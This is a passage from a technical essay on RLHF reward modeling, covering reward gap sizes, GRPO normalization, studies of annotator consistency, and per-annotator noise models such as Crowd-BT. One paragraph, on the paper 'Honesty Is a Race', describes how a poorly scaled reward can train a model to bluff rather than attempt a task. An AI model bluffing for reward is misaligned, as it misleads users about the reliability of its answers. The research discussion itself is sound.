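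A second result in their paper is that two reward functions imply the same preferences over models exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other, plus an amount that can differ from prompt to prompt. The zero point of each prompt's scores can therefore be arbitrary, but the unit has to be the same for every prompt, and choices alone don't guarantee that.

Comparing responses to different prompts could help reveal the size of reward gaps. If annotators rank a good medical answer above two poems and a bad medical answer below both, the gap between the medical answers must be larger than the gap between the poems. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* simulated comparisons across prompts and found that they improved reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. But its simulated annotators were reward models, which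 can score any response, while a person may not know what it means for a poem to be better than a medical answer.

### Uncertain outcomes and combined scores

Gap sizes also matter when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a model can either give an answer that has a 70% chance of being correct or decline to answer. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and declining earns something in between. Answering earns 0.7 on average, so the model should answer if declining earns 0.6 and decline if it earns 0.8, even though the three outcomes rank the same in both cases.

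*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a similar choice in reinforcement learning, between an attempt that may fail and a bluff that earns a smaller reward. When the model bluffs equally often on every task, training that only subtracts the average reward favors attempts if a valid attempt earns more than 1/p times as much as a bluff, where p is the average chance that an attempt is valid. If 80% of attempts are valid, a valid attempt must earn more than 1.25 times as much as a bluff. A reward model that correctly ranks valid attempts above bluffs would still teach the model to bluff if the gap between their rewards were too small.

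Choosing between language models is also a choice under uncertainty, because the developer doesn't know which prompts users will send. Whitfill and Slocum use this parallel to prove that, under standard assumptions about rational choice, a developer's preferences over models can be expressed as a sum of rewards weighted by the probability of each response. The size of reward gaps matters in such a sum, because whether a small chance of a terrible answer outweighs a large chance of a slightly better one partly depends on how much worse or better those answers are.

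The size of reward gaps also matters when developers add several scores together. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines a score for specific requirements, a score for overall quality and, where possible, the share of automatic checks that a response passes. The quality score runs from 0 to 10, so the researchers divide it by 10 to keep it from dominating the others. Suppose one response scores 0.9 on requirements and 7 on quality, and another scores 0.2 and 8. Adding the raw scores favors the second response, 8.2 to 7.9. After the division, the total favors the first, 1.6 to 1.0, even though the order on each criterion hasn't changed.

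Rescaling scores to the same range doesn't make equal differences equally valuable. Each reward model trained on choices also learns gaps relative to its own annotators' noise. If annotators judge harmlessness more consistently than helpfulness, adding the two rewards gives harmlessness unintended extra weight.

### What normalization removes

Even if a reward model has learned the right gaps, the training algorithm may discard them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes an advantage for each one. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the advantage:

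advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Subtracting the mean from a group's rewards removes only their arbitrary zero, but dividing by the standard deviation also removes their unit. Suppose three responses to a medical question have rewards of −4, 0 and 4, and three recipes have rewards of −0.1, 0 and 0.1. Both groups get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, although the medical gaps are 40 times as large.

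In groups of three or more responses to a prompt, the relative spacing of the rewards affects the advantages, so rewards of 0, 1 and 2 produce different advantages from rewards of 0, 1.9 and 2. In a group of two, as Vojnovic and Yun point out, the better response always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, so only their order matters.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models after pretraining, does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation when training a search agent, because doing so "erases the size of the reward gap". With the division, an attempt that beats 15 tied attempts gets an advantage of 3.75 whether it wins by 1.0 or by 0.1 of partial credit. This is a particular problem when rewards are noisy. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, shows that when the differences within a group are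 about as large as the estimation error, the division produces full-sized advantages whose signs depend on chance.

The division also changes the KL penalty. Vojnovic and Yun show that, for large groups, dividing is equivalent to multiplying beta by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. Prompts with small reward differences get a weaker penalty, so the policy can move as far for a trivial improvement as for an important one. With two possible responses, the size of the gap has no effect. If the reference model produces both equally often and beta is 0.5, their formula implies that the policy settles at 95% for the better response, whether the gap is 2 or 0.01. At 0.04, the default beta in a widely used software library, it settles above 99.8%.

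These figures assume very large groups and ignore GRPO's limit on the size of each update. GRPO also uses a different form of the KL penalty from standard RLHF, but the gap disappears because of the division. Vojnovic and Yun show that removing the division restores the reward term of RLHF, and that also replacing the penalty gives a policy like the exponential one above.

Developers can instead divide by one standard deviation for the whole batch of prompts, which keeps advantages at a convenient size without erasing differences between prompts. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* compares the two options by adding up the squared advantages for each prompt. Dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation gives the same total to every prompt whose rewards vary. With batch division, a prompt's total is proportional to its share of the variance in rewards, so the medical question above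 would have 1,600 times the recipe's total.

Normalization can also distort combined scores and how training treats risky choices. *CONCUR* (2026) describes eight correct responses, one of which has a slightly lower secondary score. If developers standardize each score before adding them, correctness contributes nothing because all eight responses are tied, while the response with the lower secondary score gets −2.47 on that score, however small the gap. In the bluffing example, *Honesty Is a Race* finds that standardizing makes the threshold depend on the group size, how often the model bluffs and how the chances of success vary between tasks, so the rewards alone no longer determine which behavior training encourages.

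### Should developers drop the division?

Liu and colleagues made the first widely adopted proposal to stop dividing by the standard deviation of rewards. They were concerned that, when a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, because the standard deviation is smallest on those questions. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes both this division and the division by response length. It made incorrect answers much shorter while maintaining accuracy, but because both changes were made together, the result doesn't show the effect of either one alone.

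Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how the division affects training with right-or-wrong rewards. Let p be the chance that the model answers a question correctly. Without the division, training maximizes the average of p. With the division and large groups, it maximizes the average of 2·arcsin(√p), which weights each question by 1/√(p(1 − p)). A question with p = 5% gets 2.3 times the weight of one with p = 50%. This extra weight can be useful, as in a controlled simulation where GRPO improved on the hardest questions and Dr. GRPO stalled.

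Experiments on dropping the division have had mixed results. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number with arithmetic, and found that the division generally hurt final performance. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that removing it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score for faithfully expressing uncertainty by 0.06 on average. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school math and found gains no larger than the variation between runs. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy in two runs, against 52.6% for standard GRPO.

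Ge and Liang (2026) defend the division in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, arguing that it works like an adaptive step size and proving that it speeds up convergence under mild conditions. But their theory predicts a benefit only when prompts differ enough, and their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model found no statistically significant difference between the normalization schemes.

When training combines several rewards, removing the division can stop the model from learning one of them. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. With standard GRPO, the model produced the correct format 76% of the time. Without the division it never did, although its average accuracy fell only from 30.2% to 29.3%. Normalizing each reward separately before adding them, which puts both on the same scale, gave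 the best results, with 81% correct formatting and 32.8% accuracy.

Much of this evidence comes from tasks with right-or-wrong rewards, where the gap between a correct and an incorrect answer is always 1. Those experiments test how much weight to give hard questions, not strong preferences. Weng and colleagues use graded rewards for open-ended tasks such as writing, and switch the division off. But higher benchmark scores don't show whether a model improved most on the prompts where improvement mattered most.

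The best choice also depends on how accurate the reward model's gaps are. If its largest gaps reflect how consistently annotators spot typos, a recipe that preserves gaps will give the most weight to fixing typos. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation would give typos and medical errors equal weight, which is also wrong, but the weights wouldn't depend on how noisy the annotators were.

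## How consistent are human raters?

When annotators split seven to three, the Bradley-Terry loss is the same whether they hold firm but opposing views or are all unsure. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring both how often one annotator repeats a choice and how often two annotators agree.

Simple arithmetic connects the two. For one pair of responses, let p be the chance that a particular annotator picks A. Suppose p has mean m and variance V across annotators, and that repeated judgments are independent. Then

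agreement between two annotators = m² + (1 − m)²

consistency of one annotator = m² + (1 − m)² + 2V

If every annotator picks A with probability 0.7, agreement and consistency are both 58%. If 70% of annotators always pick A and 30% always pick B, agreement is still 58% but consistency is 100%. On average, consistency can't be lower than agreement, and the difference between them measures how much annotators' stable preferences differ.

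### The same person asked twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test of whether people repeat their judgments of chatbot responses. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer drew on personal details they had supplied. They could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of these pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs, or 68%. The other 24 may not all be reversals, since a move to "about the same" would also count as a change. The researchers had selected pairs in which the personal details made a substantial difference, so the pairs weren't typical.

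Ignoring ties, if people have the same chance of picking their favored response in every pair, a repeat rate of 68% implies that this chance is 80%, or a D/T of 1.4. But people who were certain about 36% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would also have a repeat rate of 68%, so the rate for a whole dataset doesn't determine the gap for any one pair.

The paper's model correctly predicts 72.8% of strong preferences, which the paper describes as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people repeated them. By the same arithmetic, a perfect model could score from 74% to 85%, so the paper's model may have more room to improve than this comparison suggests.

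Larger studies of repeated choices come from outside RLHF. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of the comparisons in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing the order of the patients and their features. In the larger of their two studies, the 82 participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones. Misclicks explain little of this inconsistency, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

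These percentages are much higher than 68% partly because they measure something different. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give the same answer on two randomly chosen occasions only 76% of the time.

In one of the controversial comparisons, participants chose one patient 53% of the time and the other 47%, so answers from two different people would match only about half the time. Yet the average participant gave their usual answer 86% of the time. Someone flipping a coin 20 times would get the more common side about 59% of the time on average, so many participants clearly had settled but opposing views. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled choices would learn a gap of only about 0.12 between the two patients' scores, as if hardly anyone had a preference.

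Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. The researchers also fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's other choices and used it to estimate the gap in score between the two patients in each repeated comparison. People were less consistent when the estimated gap was smaller, as the model predicts. This supports using choice frequency to measure preference strength when one person answers one kind of question. The 404 were probably unusually careful, though, because they were the only ones among 1,410 participants who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions.

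### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many responses in RLHF data don't reflect genuine preferences. They studied two datasets that use 100-point scales: PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers compared ratings that the same annotator gave to prompts with similar meanings, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's scores.

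By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median annotator's inconsistency rate was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. One PRISM annotator saw three identical exchanges in which the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help, and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100.

The overall rates are hard to interpret, especially for PRISM. An appendix uses the same similarity threshold and cut-off but counts 43,933 pairs, of which 55% are inconsistent. The paper doesn't explain why this differs from the 20% rate. Similar prompts can also receive different responses, which an annotator may reasonably score differently. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses.

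The PluriHarms rate has a similar problem, because only three of its seven prompt pairs made the same request in different words. On those three, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, and the average score fell from 80 to 65 with the change in wording. In the other four pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful, so a careful annotator should have rated the two differently. On these pairs, 8% of ratings put the prompts in the wrong order by more than 15 points.

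To rule out differences in content, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 PRISM cases in which an annotator scored exactly the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. They sorted the cases by likely cause.

| Label | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The annotator has no real preference | A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
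| Constructed preference | 14 | The annotator forms a view on the spot, and the response can reasonably be judged in several ways | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | The annotator misread the response or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | The annotator has a real view that is still forming | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

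These labels are the researchers' interpretations of the content, not reports from the annotators. The researchers labelled all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. They also left out repeats with similar scores, so the analysis can't show how common inconsistency is.

Ratings also don't translate directly into choices. An annotator might score a greeting 50 on one occasion because it is unremarkable and 100 on another because nothing is wrong with it, yet choose it over a rude reply every time. The PRISM and PluriHarms results therefore show that people's ratings can be unstable, but they don't give a temperature for pairwise comparisons.

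Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, by 13 points on average. Removing them changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Instead of using repeats, this analysis measures inconsistency by comparing how much an annotator's ratings vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. An annotator who carefully distinguished mild from severe privacy violations would therefore look inconsistent. The result shows that the choice of annotators can change harm labels, but not that people who change their minds are more lenient.

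Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in this measure. The prompts' theme explained more than four times as much variance as the annotator did, which points to a weakness of models that give each annotator a single noise level.

### Objections to the non-attitude argument

Ghafouri and colleagues list six alternative views. Better noise models might account for the inconsistency, or it might average out over many judgments. Repeating questions might cost too much. The inconsistency might simply come from inattention. Human feedback might become less important as developers rely more on answers that a program can check. The problem might also be too rare to affect real models, which they agree is still an open question.

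They reply to the first objection that an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on wording. This is less convincing for pairwise choices. If annotators have no preference and choose at random, they pick each response half the time, and Bradley-Terry correctly learns a reward gap of zero. The argument is stronger when choices follow something irrelevant, such as a technical phrase or the order of the responses, because the model can learn a large gap with no preference behind it.

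They respond to the concern about inattention by saying that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation job, and they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. If an annotator's true repeat rate is 80%, an estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of 9 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect someone who clicks at random, but not to rank careful annotators.

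### Different people asked once

Agreement rates are much easier to find. The InstructGPT contractors' rate of 72.6% is fairly typical for choices between chatbot responses, where random choices would agree 50% of the time if ties weren't allowed. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) reports 72% agreement on 119 examples, each judged by two annotators, with half credit when only one of them declared a tie. *HREF* (2024) collected four judgments per pair and found agreement of about 60% to 74%, depending on the kind of task. Its annotators were careful. Only 16 of 50 candidates joined the final group after a qualification test, and they spent an average of three minutes on each judgment.

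Agreement can be lower on more subjective questions. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time.

The rate at which raters agree with each other also sets a minimum for how often they would repeat their own choices on average. If repeated judgments are independent, that minimum is 72.6% for InstructGPT's contractors.

Many disagreements between raters are about whether two responses differ meaningfully, rather than which one is better. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house annotators with members of the public on 209 pairs. The groups agreed on 70% and took opposite sides on only 4.5%. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people comparing research ideas gave the same answer 44% of the time and contradicted each other only 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one person saw a tie and the other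 didn't. If everyone who saw a tie had to pick a side by coin flip, at most 67% of answers would match. Raters who are forced to choose can therefore agree only about two thirds of the time even if they rarely hold opposite views.

Some published figures are much higher because they describe filtered data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for its dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalizes large differences more than small ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues consider earlier datasets, such as Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, released in 2022, low quality, partly because of weaker models and limited checks on crowdworkers.

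Three to five annotators judged each HelpSteer3 pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues then kept the three judgments closest to one another and discarded the pair if those differed by more than 2. If five annotators answered −3, −1, 1, 2 and 3, for example, the filter would keep 1, 2 and 3, making a three-to-two split look unanimous. Wang and colleagues attribute the high kappa partly to this filtering, along with stricter recruitment and quality control. The kappa of 0.89 doesn't measure how often the original annotators agreed.

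Agreement is also an uncertain guide to preference strength. *ResponseRank* uses it as a proxy in its language-model experiments but warns that such signals are often noisy and confounded. In the kidney study, agreement near 50% would have suggested that preferences were weak, but participants mostly had firm ones.

### Taste, ambiguity and error

If several annotators each labeled the same pairs more than once, researchers could separate stable differences between annotators from changes in each annotator's own judgments, but RLHF datasets rarely include these repeated labels.

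On the kidney study comparison that split 53 to 47, two people would disagree about 50% of the time, and one person asked twice would give different answers at most about 24% of the time. At least half of the disagreement between people therefore reflected stable differences between them. This rough estimate comes from one moral dilemma and may not apply to comparisons of chatbot responses.

Stable differences between annotators can come from different interpretations of the instructions as well as from different tastes. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another, emotionally supportive. Each would answer consistently, so asking them again wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding. Clearer instructions might resolve it, but not a real difference in what people want.

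Some evidence suggests that the wording of instructions affects how much raters agree. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, even though annotators confirmed that the task was the same. A drop this large suggests that some published disagreement comes from how developers word their instructions.

Plain error seems rare when people pay attention and the answer is clear. On the uncontroversial kidney comparisons, participants departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rating the similarity of two responses gave identical responses the maximum score in 46 of 48 judgments. Less selected groups may be much noisier. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments (16%) because of incomplete pairs,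 failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior. For ordinary chatbot comparisons, it remains unknown how much inconsistency comes from taste, ambiguity or error.

### Are stronger labels more reliable?

If strength labels such as "much better" carry information about the reward gap, people should repeat strong preferences more often than weak ones. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did, repeating 34 of 46 choices they had first labeled "much better" (74%) and 17 of 29 labeled "slightly better" (59%). If all pairs with the same label had the same gap, these rates would imply a D/T of about 1.7 for "much better" and 0.9 for "slightly better".

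But the difference of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, even before accounting for all the judgments coming from ten people, so it could easily be due to chance. The researchers still considered the "slightly better" judgments too unreliable and left them out when training and testing their reward model.

Khorasani and colleagues ran a much larger test on HelpSteer3, using agreement between annotators instead of repeated choices. They hid one annotator's judgment and kept the case only if the remaining annotators all preferred the same response. They then averaged the strength of those preferences, from 1 to 3, and checked whether the hidden annotator preferred the same response.

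| Average strength of the other judgments | Hidden judgments | Hidden annotator agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Above 1.5 and below 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The difference between the top and bottom groups was 3.65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 4.3). A larger portion of the data, with 57,566 hidden judgments, gave a difference of 4.2 points. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that stronger labels predict more reproducible choices. The result applies only when the other annotators already agree, and it doesn't show that the steps between labels are equal or that the labels are calibrated confidence levels. It also can't distinguish a larger reward gap from a larger gap relative to noise.

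A more basic problem is that HelpSteer3's filter could produce this pattern by itself. The filter removes any pair whose three retained judgments differ by more than 2, so two annotators can prefer different responses only if one answers −1 and the other 1. If the average strength of the other judgments exceeds 1.5, at least one of them must be 2 or 3, and the filter would already have removed any pair with a hidden judgment on the opposite side. Agreement in the top two groups therefore has to be 100%, whether or not strong labels are more reliable.

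The audit's counts fit this explanation exactly. The 96.35% figure implies 118 disagreements. A pair that splits two to one contributes one usable hidden judgment, because the remaining two annotators agree only when the dissenter's judgment is hidden. A unanimous pair contributes three. Together, 118 split pairs and 2,349 unanimous ones give 7,165 judgments, the number in the audit. The audit is therefore very weak evidence that stated strength tracks reliability. The same test on the judgments collected before filtering would be much more informative.

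### Changes over time

A fixed temperature assumes that an annotator is equally noisy throughout the work and keeps the same preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress may change those preferences. Annotators who spend long periods reading about abuse or self-harm, for example, might start to favor responses that offer immediate comfort. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no measurements of annotators. The hypothesis is based on evidence of psychological strain among content moderators and people who label unsafe material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge having less direct evidence about people who rank chatbot responses.

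They explain why even a small shift could matter. Suppose strained annotators make 20% of the judgments, and strain raises the chance of picking the comforting response by 15 percentage points. An even split then becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift, and the reward model would learn a reward gap of 0.12. With a beta of 0.1, the policy would multiply the odds of the comforting response by about 3.3. Fatigue that only made annotators click more randomly would instead shrink the learned gaps toward zero.

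Shared working conditions could also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. In one illustration, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 annotators who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within each group. Together, these annotators are about as informative as 48 independent people. They say nobody has measured this correlation for RLHF annotators.

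Testing for drift within a session would require timestamps and annotator IDs. The hypothesis would be weaker if annotators' choices stayed stable after accounting for the topic, the model version and changes in the instructions. The most direct prediction, that annotators' preference for comforting responses grows as they see more distressing content, can only be tested with companies' private records of what each annotator has seen.

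Keswani and colleagues tracked changes over days by fitting a separate model to each participant's kidney choices in each session. The models' predictions matched each other less well the further apart the sessions were. Purely random errors would make the models differ, but the differences wouldn't grow with time. Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients. They may have grown tired and taken shortcuts, or they may have decided after some thought which features mattered, and their choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

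## Can each annotator be given a temperature?

Standard training gives every annotator the same temperature. If some annotators are noisier than others, this shrinks the reward gaps and also changes their relative sizes.

Suppose two annotators assign the same rewards to responses, but one has T = 1 and the other T = 4, and each makes half the judgments. The table shows the reward gap that a Bradley-Terry model with T = 1 would fit to their pooled choices.

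| True gap | Picks better response, T = 1 | Same, T = 4 | Pooled | Fitted gap | Fitted ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 88% | 62% | 75% | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 82% | 91% | 2.28 | 0.38 |
| 12 | 99.999% | 95% | 98% | 3.72 | 0.31 |

A true gap of 6 is three times a true gap of 2, but its fitted gap is only about twice as large. Rescaling can't correct this, because the relationship between true and fitted gaps is not linear. When the true gap is large, the noisy annotator makes nearly all the mistakes, so the fitted gap grows at the rate for that annotator alone. Eventually, adding 4 to the true gap adds only 1 to the fitted gap.

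The distortion is different if the two annotators work on different subjects. Suppose the noisy annotator judges all the medical answers and the careful one judges all the recipes. The reward model then learns a medical gap of 6 as 1.5 and a recipe gap of 2 as 2, so it scores the smaller improvement as the larger one.

### Fitting rewards and temperatures together

An obvious remedy is to give each annotator a their own temperature:

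P(a picks A over B) = sigmoid(D/T_a)

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, proposed this model for ranking a fixed set of items, along with versions for other kinds of noise. The rewards are the same for everyone, and only the noise differs. The fitting procedure looks for the rewards and temperatures that together make all the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means maximizing

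Σ over annotators a, Σ over a's comparisons, of log sigmoid((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / T_a)

Jin and colleagues average each annotator's terms and then add up the averages, so an annotator who made 1,000 judgments has no more weight than one who made 50.

With Gumbel or normal noise, it is easy to fit the rewards with the temperatures fixed, or the values of 1/T_a with the rewards fixed. Fitting both at once is harder because the joint problem can have several local optima. Jin and colleagues therefore alternate between a small step on the rewards and a small step on 1/T_a. They prove that this converges quickly to nearly the right values if it starts close enough to them.

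The step on the temperatures compares each annotator's choices with the current rewards. If an annotator picks the better response in 75% of pairs with a reward gap of 2.2, the best temperature for that annotator is 2. The step on the rewards then gives noisy annotators less influence. If an annotator with temperature T_a picks the worse response in a pair with a current gap of D, the gradient reduces the gap with magnitude sigmoid(D/T_a)/T_a. For a gap of 2, this is 0.88 at T_a = 1 and 0.16 at T_a = 4.

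The procedure can find only ratios between temperatures because of the ambiguity between gaps and noise, so someone has to choose a reference, for example by setting one annotator's temperature, or the average, to 1. All gaps are then in units of the reference noise level. This is enough to correct the bent scale in the table, but not to show how strong anyone's preferences are in absolute terms.

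Finding the ratios also requires overlap between annotators. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model of this kind determines the rewards and the annotators' parameters, apart from an arbitrary zero and unit, if comparisons link all the items and shared comparisons link all the annotators. Two annotators are linked if both judged the same pair and its two items have different rewards.

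The example with medical answers and recipes fails the second condition. Multiplying all the medical gaps and the medical annotator's temperature by ten would fit the data equally well. Annotator temperatures therefore can't fix the problem when annotators specialize, unless the developer also has them judge some of the same pairs. A reward model partly connects their data, because one network scores every response. But Hosseini and colleagues describe this as an effect of how the model is trained, which doesn't guarantee that the ratios are right.

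Each annotator also has to make enough judgments. If the true gaps were all 2 and already known, 20 judgments from an annotator with T_a = 1 would give an estimate of 1/T_a with a standard error of about 0.35. That isn't precise enough to distinguish a temperature of 1 from 1.5, for which 1/T_a is 0.67.

### Careless clicks

Temperature is only one way to describe an unreliable annotator. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced an earlier model, Crowd-BT, that gives each annotator a probability η of agreeing with the true preference:

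P(a picks A over B) = η_a · sigmoid(D) + (1 − η_a) · sigmoid(−D)

A perfect annotator has an η of 1. Someone who clicks at random has an η of 0.5, which makes the probability 50% whatever the gap, so their choices have no effect on the rewards. Someone who always gives the opposite answer has an η of 0.

The two models differ most when the gap is large. An annotator with an η of 0.9 and one with a temperature of 1.41 both pick the better response 80% of the time when the gap is 2. When the gap is 6, the annotator with the temperature of 1.41 picks it 98.6% of the time, but the Crowd-BT annotator picks it only 90% of the time, which is the maximum for an η of 0.9. Crowd-BT thus suits people who sometimes click without reading, and the temperature model suits people who read everything but have trouble with close calls, though real annotators probably make both kinds of mistake.

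Chen and colleagues compared the two models on real data. They asked 624 people on a crowdsourcing platform which of two passages was harder to read, and collected 12,728 judgments on 491 documents with known reading levels. They then measured how often each model put two documents in the right order.

| Model | Pairs of documents in the right order |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair, then Bradley-Terry | 66.9% |
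| Bradley-Terry | 68.2% |
| Bradley-Terry with a noise level for each annotator | 68.6% |
| Crowd-BT | 69.8% |

These figures all use the same regularization setting. The improvements are small, perhaps partly because most of the annotators were already good. Crowd-BT estimated that about half of them were perfect. Each person also made only about 20 judgments on average, which is too few to estimate an individual noise level well. The comparison measures only the order of the documents, so it doesn't show whether either model corrects the sizes of the gaps between them.

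Jin and colleagues object that Crowd-BT drops Thurstone's assumption that people compare noisy inner impressions, and that it is hard to extend to rankings of three or more items. They report that their model outperformed existing methods on two real tasks, judging the difficulty of English texts and the populations of countries.

### Reversed labels

Some annotators get most answers wrong, perhaps because they misread the instructions and click on the worse response. A positive temperature can't represent them, because even an infinite one only lowers their expected accuracy to 50%. Crowd-BT can represent them with an η near 0, which makes it treat each of their picks as a vote for the other response. The temperature model can do the same if 1/T_a is allowed to be negative, as Jin and colleagues do. The size of 1/T_a then measures how consistent an annotator is, and its sign shows whether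 their labels are reversed.

Negative values of 1/T_a create a new ambiguity, because changing the sign of every reward and every 1/T_a leaves all the choice probabilities the same. The data therefore fit equally well whether a few annotators are reversed or all the others are. This matters much more than the ambiguity about units, since a policy trained on rewards with the wrong sign would learn to produce the worst responses.

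The starting point of the fitting procedure usually determines whether it finds the correct ranking or the reversed one. Chen and colleagues start by assuming that every annotator is perfect, which works when most annotators are good. In a simulation where the average η was 0.67, Crowd-BT put 87% of pairs in the right order, against 80% for Bradley-Terry. With an average η of 0.33, the same procedure got 11% right, because it had settled on the reversed ranking. Starting from each annotator's accuracy on five pairs with known answers raised this to 90%.

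Hosseini and colleagues studied the same problem in reinforcement learning, where simulated annotators compare clips of a simulated robot's behavior. Their method learns a reward network together with a signed "trust" value for each annotator, which takes the place of 1/T_a. All annotators start with the same trust value and all reward gaps start at zero, so the first updates follow the majority. As the network learns, trust rises for annotators who agree with its rewards, falls toward zero for those who choose at random, and becomes negative for those who consistently disagree.

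In offline tests with three reliable annotators and one reversed one, this procedure found the right orientation in all 200 runs. It succeeded in only 36% of runs when it started from large random rewards, because the first trust updates favored whichever annotators agreed with those rewards. With one reliable annotator and three reversed ones, the majority rule failed every time. Hosseini and colleagues also tried every mixture of reliable, random and reversed annotators in groups of ten, and the method was right about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones.

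They then used the learned rewards to train robots, again with one of the four annotators giving reversed labels. On Sweep-Into, a manipulation task, their method reached a success rate of about 85%, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. A method that filters out suspicious comparisons reached about half their method's rate, and one that weights all annotators equally stayed near zero. The differences were smaller when the fourth annotator chose at random, because reversing random labels recovers no information.

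In one of the robot tasks, they also replaced signed trust with a Crowd-BT-style probability of answering correctly. The robot learned more slowly and ended with a return of about 850 instead of 950. The result on reading difficulty was the opposite, but here the simulated annotators followed the temperature formula exactly, which favored signed trust.

These results show that the method can recognize bad annotators, but they provide less evidence about reward gaps. To keep training stable, the method passes trust through a function that levels off, so reliable annotators get similar values even if some are noisier than others. This removes part of the variation in temperature that distorts the reward scale.

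### Assuming too little noise

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found in simulations that overestimating a person's temperature did much less harm than underestimating it, so a developer who can't estimate it well is safer guessing too high. The simulations used small grid worlds in which an agent had to infer which colors of square a person liked. A temperature estimated from 20 calibration questions worked almost as well as the true value, and much better than the default of 1 when the person was very noisy.

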